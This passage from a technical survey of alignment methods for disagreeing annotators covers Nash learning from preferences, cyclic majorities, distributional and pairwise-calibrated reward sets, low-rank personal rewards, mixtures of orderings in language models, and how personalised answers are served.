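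The theorem covers games in which the payoff is the preference between responses, but Formenti and colleagues mainly used a different payoff, the disagreement among several pair models described in the previous section. A game with this payoff doesn't resolve cycles. If all the models predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three comparisons count as settled. The game would draw attention to the cycle only if the models disagreed about one of the majorities, in which case more labels could show whether the cycle is real.

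### Random answers and unstable mixtures

Pásztor and colleagues object that a mixture can be undesirable where consistency matters. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, as may one user who asks twice. But language models usually choose their words at random, and the game adds lasting randomness only when no response has majority support against all the others. In that case, a majority would prefer some other response to any single answer the model always gave. A fixed answer may still be better for a company's refund policy, where treating customers alike matters more than the majority's preference. For a poem or a list of ideas, variety does little harm. A developer could also draw once from the mixture for each user and keep that answer, which would make the model consistent for each user but not across users.

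Near-duplicates can also cause instability. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unaffected by exact copies but can change when the list gains an approximate copy, however close. For example, if people prefer a new version of C to the original 50.1% of the time, and it does as well as C against A and B, all of C's probability moves to the new version. This change is minor because the new version says almost the same thing as C, and A and B keep their probabilities. More generally, if the original lottery is unique, adding a sufficiently close copy can change the combined probability of the two versions only slightly. Larger changes are possible when ties allow several maximal lotteries, because a near-copy can then determine which one results.

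The mixture can also change abruptly when a shift in preferences breaks the cycle. While the cycle lasts, the change is smooth. Munos and colleagues give a three-way cycle in which a tiny change in the mix of people makes RLHF switch from one response to another, while the Nash solution changes smoothly. If one of the seven annotators who rank C, A, B swapped A and B, those two responses would tie, and any mixture of A and B with at least 75% B would be a maximal lottery. If a second annotator did the same, the lottery would always give B, so two votes out of 20 would raise B's probability from 67% to 100%.

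Narrow majorities are hard to measure, so errors in the pair model can cause the same jump. The guarantee, however, weakens only gradually. If the model's estimate for every pair is within 5 percentage points of the true preference, the policy that solves the estimated game wins at least 45% of the time against any rival, even if it is far from the true maximal lottery. This requires accurate estimates for every response a rival might give. A small average error on ordinary responses is not enough, because Formenti and colleagues' experiments show that policies can learn to find comparisons on which pair models are wrong.

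### Costs of training and rare cycles

Nash learning usually needs more computation than RLHF. Each training step compares two responses, so the developer has to generate an opponent's response and run a pair model on both. A blended opponent needs even more computation, because generating its response requires both the current policy and the reference model. Methods that compare several samples from the current policy don't need a separate opponent, because each sample can serve as an opponent for the others.

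Training can also be less stable because the opponent keeps changing. The penalty, blended opponents and trial steps all reduce circling, and each has a convergence proof in simple settings. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental, and the results of Munos and colleagues varied considerably with the opponent. The best blends gave the reference model a weight of 12.5% to 37.5%. With a weight of 75%, the policy won only 28.4% of its comparisons with RLHF.

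If cycles matter as little as they seemed to in the Arena votes, the game may bring little benefit in return for these drawbacks. Without a cycle, the game still helps if the standard fit ranks the Condorcet winner below another response, as it does for the five annotators in the earlier example. But a developer with several labels per pair could also correct that ranking by training an ordinary reward on the majority label for each pair.

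Munos and colleagues point out that the two objectives can differ even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a reward of 1, and another gives a response with a reward of 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2 against 1, but people prefer the first policy's response 66% of the time. The game limits how much a very high reward can count, which may also make the policy less sensitive to a reward model's mistakes.

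Nash methods have beaten reward-based ones by about 60% to 40% in small published experiments, but these gains are hard to interpret because none of the experiments separated prompts with a cycle from prompts without one. The gains could come from handling cycles, from bounded payoffs, or from a pair model that predicts preferences better. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train both kinds of policy from the same pair model, using each response's average win rate as the reward for the reward-based policy. They could then have people compare the two policies' responses separately on prompts with and without a measured cycle.

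## Learning separate rewards for different annotators

The pooled preferences of the 20 annotators form a cycle, but no annotator's own preferences do. A separate reward can therefore represent each annotator's preferences exactly. Annotators with the same ranking can share a reward, so four rewards cover the whole group. In the table, each reward counts as a vote for the response it scores higher.

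| Share of annotators | Reward of A, B, C | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2, 1, 0 | A | B | A |
| 40% | 0, 2, 1 | B | B | C |
| 35% | 1, 0, 2 | A | C | C |
| 5% | 0, 1, 2 | B | C | C |
| **All** | – | **A, 55%** | **B, 60%** | **C, 80%** |

The weighted votes reproduce every pooled percentage, although no single reward can.

Separate rewards don't help when the cycle lies within one person's judgments. The annotator who ignored small differences in accuracy preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and even a reward fitted to that person alone must contradict one of these preferences. If everyone judged this way, annotators would be unanimous on each pair, but each reward can match at most two of the three preferences, so no set of rewards could predict more than a two-thirds majority on all three pairs. Where people change their standards between sessions or work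 under different instructions, a developer can remove the cycle by fitting one reward per session or instruction, but only if the data record which one each comparison came from.

### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, uses the same anonymous comparisons as a standard reward model but gives each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that the response's value depends on something missing from the data, such as who is judging. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and

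$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The method can detect that a response has a wide range of scores without knowing who made each comparison, because the range affects how often the response wins against different competitors. A middling response should beat poor ones and lose to excellent ones. If it instead wins about half the time against both, a wide range fits the comparisons well and a single score fits them badly.

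Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset by the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' averages. The rest comes from the spread around each average. In the version with normal curves, this share was 0.89 for comparisons judged by helpfulness, 0.77 for those judged by harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the standards lowered the share in both versions, but the versions differ so much that a single value is hard to interpret.

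They also used the spread to make the reward more cautious, by scoring each response at the bottom 1% of its range. On the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the version with evenly spaced scores then scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward trained on the same mixed data. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the rate was 32.1% when they used average scores.

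This method can reveal disagreement, but it can't fully represent the cycle among the 20 annotators. With normal curves, a majority always prefers the response with the higher mean, so no cycle is possible. The other version can produce some cycles, but it treats the scores of different responses as independent. The annotators' tastes are correlated (for example, eight of them rank B first, C second and A last), and a model that assumes independence can't quite reproduce their comparisons.

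### A small set of rewards that matches the votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of weighted rewards like the four in the table. They call a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error by the average squared difference between that weight and that share. The method requires several labels per pair to estimate the shares, but it doesn't require annotator identities.

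Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known percentages. But a small set can be approximately calibrated, just as a small poll can approximate public opinion. If we drew $n$ consistent annotators at random and gave each one's reward equal weight, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4n)$. Some set of 25 rewards therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points.

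To build a set, the researchers fit one reward to the vote shares, fit the next to the errors that remain, and readjust the weights after each addition. They tested this with rewards based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three of their four datasets had labels from people, and the fourth used scores from models. On new prompts, sets of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off at around six rewards.

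That comparison also counts the single reward as a vote, so it predicts 100% or 0% for every pair. A Bradley–Terry reward predicts percentages in between, which can be much closer to the data, as they are for the 20 annotators.

| Model of the 20 annotators | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Best single reward, counted as a vote | 0.168 |
| Standard fit, with its predicted percentages | 0.023 |
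| Best two rewards, counted as votes | 0.017 |
| Best three rewards, counted as votes | 0.0003 |
| Four rewards, counted as votes | 0 |

Fitting two rewards barely improves on the standard fit's percentages, while fitting three nearly eliminates the error. Halpern and colleagues count votes partly because a trained policy depends mostly on the order of the rewards. Counting votes is reasonable for judging policies, but it overstates how badly one reward describes the data.

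A set of rewards can also match the votes without matching the annotators' actual rankings. Suppose 3 annotators rank A, B, C; 9 rank B, C, A; 7 rank C, A, B; and 1 ranks A, C, B. Majorities then prefer A to B by 11 to 9, B to C by 12 to 8 and C to A by 16 to 4, as before. But 9 people now like B best and 7 like C best, instead of 8 each. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous comparisons cannot show which group is the real one, and aim only to find some set of rewards that matches the votes.

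They also prove that a developer can remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is loose. If the error starts at 0.01, one setting of their bound allows it to reach 0.36 after removal, which is worse than predicting an even split on every pair.

### Personal rewards from shared parts

Fitting a full reward model to each person would take far more comparisons than one person can provide. Low-rank reward modelling instead learns a few basis rewards that everyone shares, and describes each person by a short list of weights:

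$$r_n(y) = w_{n1}v_1(y) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(y).$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_K$ are the basis rewards and $w_{n1}$ to $w_{nK}$ are person $n$'s weights. The developer fits the basis rewards and weights together with the Bradley–Terry model, which requires knowing which annotator made each comparison. For a new person, the developer keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the $K$ weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new person's weights.

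Two basis rewards can represent all 20 annotators. The first can give 1 to A and 0 to the others, and the second can give 1 to B and 0 to the others. Weights of 2 and 1 then produce the ranking A, B, C; weights of −1 and 1 produce B, C, A; weights of −1 and −2 produce C, A, B; and weights of −2 and −1 produce C, B, A. The original version of the method does not allow negative weights, but Freedman allows them so that one person can dislike what another likes.

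Freedman uses these personal rewards as a jury. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. As values change, the developer asks new people some of the original questions, fits their weights, and adds them to the jury. This takes little work, but it assumes that the old basis rewards cover the new people's tastes. If none of those rewards captures tone, no number of comparisons will produce a reward for someone who cares mainly about tone.

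The published test used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Freedman chose these weights by hand and used the six concerns as the basis rewards. The fitted rewards ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true rewards. This shows that the weights are easy to recover when the right basis is known, but it does not show whether a basis learned from real comparisons would work as well.

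### Several orderings inside one language model

Language models also make cyclic choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain these cycles as they would those of a group whose members disagree, as the result of several different orderings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording and the order of the options.

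In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers tested whether one set of scores with independent noise could explain such patterns, and rejected that explanation for nearly every model and task. They checked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without a majority cycle.

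They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the mixture either draws one ordering at random and applies the Bradley–Terry model to its scores or, with some probability, decides by coin toss. The mixture usually predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ordering did, and it helped most with the car dilemmas and half-lives.

In existing human answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component has 59% of the weight and favors protecting children and pregnant women. A second has 26% and favors protecting doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% follows a third ordering. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering on this task, similar to the largest human one.

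The extra orderings do not always look like values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest American city in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which Chawla and colleagues interpret as confusion about particular facts. They also acknowledge that correlated errors across items could look like several orderings. The exact number of orderings is uncertain too. In simulations, the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five, and some models' estimates were close to the limit of five.

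The mixture draws a new ordering for every comparison, so it doesn't test whether a model keeps to one ordering across several answers. Researchers could test this by asking for several comparisons in one conversation and checking whether the answers are more consistent with each other than answers from separate conversations.

### Two answers from the same person

With one comparison per person, an evenly divided group looks the same as an indifferent one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much more a second comparison reveals. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone's weight vector has the same length, and that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

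Suppose half of one population likes long answers and half likes short ones, while nobody cares about tone. In a second population, half likes formal answers and half likes informal ones, while nobody cares about length. Every comparison splits both populations evenly, so we can't tell them apart from one comparison per person. We can with two comparisons per person, if the first offers a long formal answer or a short informal one and the second offers a long informal answer or a short formal one. People in the first population choose the long answer both times or the short answer both times, while people in the second choose the long answer once and the short answer once.

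Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full distribution of tastes, given enough people and suitably varied questions. One comparison per person is enough if people also report whether their preference is strong, for almost any cutoff for what counts as strong. The strength ratings that developers usually discard could therefore help identify this distribution.

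They also prove that one ordinary comparison per person identifies the average set of weights, and so the response with the highest average reward. This proof assumes that everyone's weights have the same length, which rules out a minority with much more at stake than everybody else, as in the example of students who need a grant. Because of this assumption, the result is consistent with *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which proves that the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences.

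Two answers per person are also enough for the three responses in the running example, without assuming anything about features. If annotators are consistent, those who prefer A to B and B to C are exactly those who rank the responses A, B, C. They make up 20% of the original group and 15% of the alternative group, even though the two groups have the same pooled percentages. Each of the other five rankings is likewise identified by a pair of answers, so a developer can estimate the share of every ranking by asking each person about two randomly chosen pairs.

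The same data can reveal cycles within individuals. If everyone is consistent, the six shares add up to 100%. Someone whose three answers would form a cycle matches three of the six descriptions instead of one. Each 1% of such people therefore adds 2 percentage points to the total. For the 20 people with no settled views, the expected total is 160%, which correctly implies that 30% would contradict themselves. The developer wouldn't need anyone to judge all three pairs, but cycles caused by slips would be counted too.

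Choosing the best of three responses also provides more information than comparing them in pairs. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can identify how tastes for different responses are correlated, while pairwise comparisons cannot. In the running example, first choices would distinguish the original group from the alternative one, because 8 people choose C in the original group and 7 do in the alternative.

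An annotator who ranks several responses already provides linked comparisons, so a developer who splits rankings into pairs should store an annotator ID with each pair.

Identifying the types still takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many answers a developer needs to choose reliably between averaging the labels, personalising and asking a better question. If the measures of lasting disagreement and abstention are each 0.1 from the decision thresholds, the developer needs about 61,000 anonymous labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 1,000 answers with the option to abstain, according to their bounds. That guarantees the right decision on one question with 95% probability. Far fewer were enough in their simulations, but a developer would still have to pool evidence across similar questions.

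### Which answer each user gets

A developer with several rewards still has to decide how to use them. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy for each reward, then either matching users to policies, showing answers from several policies, or choosing a policy at random according to the weights. If the users have the same preferences as the 20 annotators, these options have the following results.

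| What users receive | See their favourite | See their least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The best response under their own reward | 100% | 0% |
| B and C side by side | 80% | 55% |
| One response from a randomly chosen reward | 36% | 31% |
| Always C | 40% | 20% |
| Always B | 40% | 35% |

Choosing at random gives users their favourite less often than always giving C does, and their least favourite more often. Its advantage is variety across many requests, which matters more for stories than for advice. Showing both B and C gives everyone their first or second choice, but users have to read two answers.

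Matching users to their own rewards avoids the cycle because nobody has to combine the rewards. This works only when different people can receive different answers. If an organisation needs one public statement or one moderation rule, the aggregation problem returns when it combines the rewards. For the four rewards here, Borda's rule picks C, while instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first-place rankings, picks B.

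Freedman found the same sensitivity to the voting rule in the simulated juries. Four voting rules chose the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury mixed centuries. On a question about gender equality, two of the rules most often chose one response for the mixed jury, and the other two most often chose a different one. These results illustrate the problem, but three questions are too few to show how common it is.

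Averaging the annotators' rewards would give more influence to people who answer more consistently, because a Bradley–Terry fit produces larger reward gaps for them. Voting avoids this because it uses only the order of each person's rewards.

To serve users individually, the developer must also learn what each one wants. Two questions, "A or B?" and "B or C?", are enough to tell the four rankings apart. But if people answer 10% of questions incorrectly, the developer will assign the wrong ranking 19% of the time. More questions would reduce the errors but take more of the user's time. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for asking, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

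Personal rewards also raise a privacy problem, because weights that predict someone's answers to moral or political questions can reveal their views even if the profile has no name. Learning the mix of tastes in a population requires much less personal data, since a developer could link two answers from the same person with a random code and never use the code again. Calibrated sets of rewards require no identities, but the developer can't tell which reward suits which user without further information. A developer needs a lasting profile only to remember a user's tastes.

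In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. Using a small set of shared rewards limits how closely the model can follow one person, but a user whose answers are always optimised for the same reward may still see only one side of an argument. Personalising length or tone does little harm, but matching a user's beliefs about a disputed fact could make the model less accurate. A developer could keep one shared reward for accuracy and safety and personalise the rest, though people would still have to agree on what belongs in the shared part.
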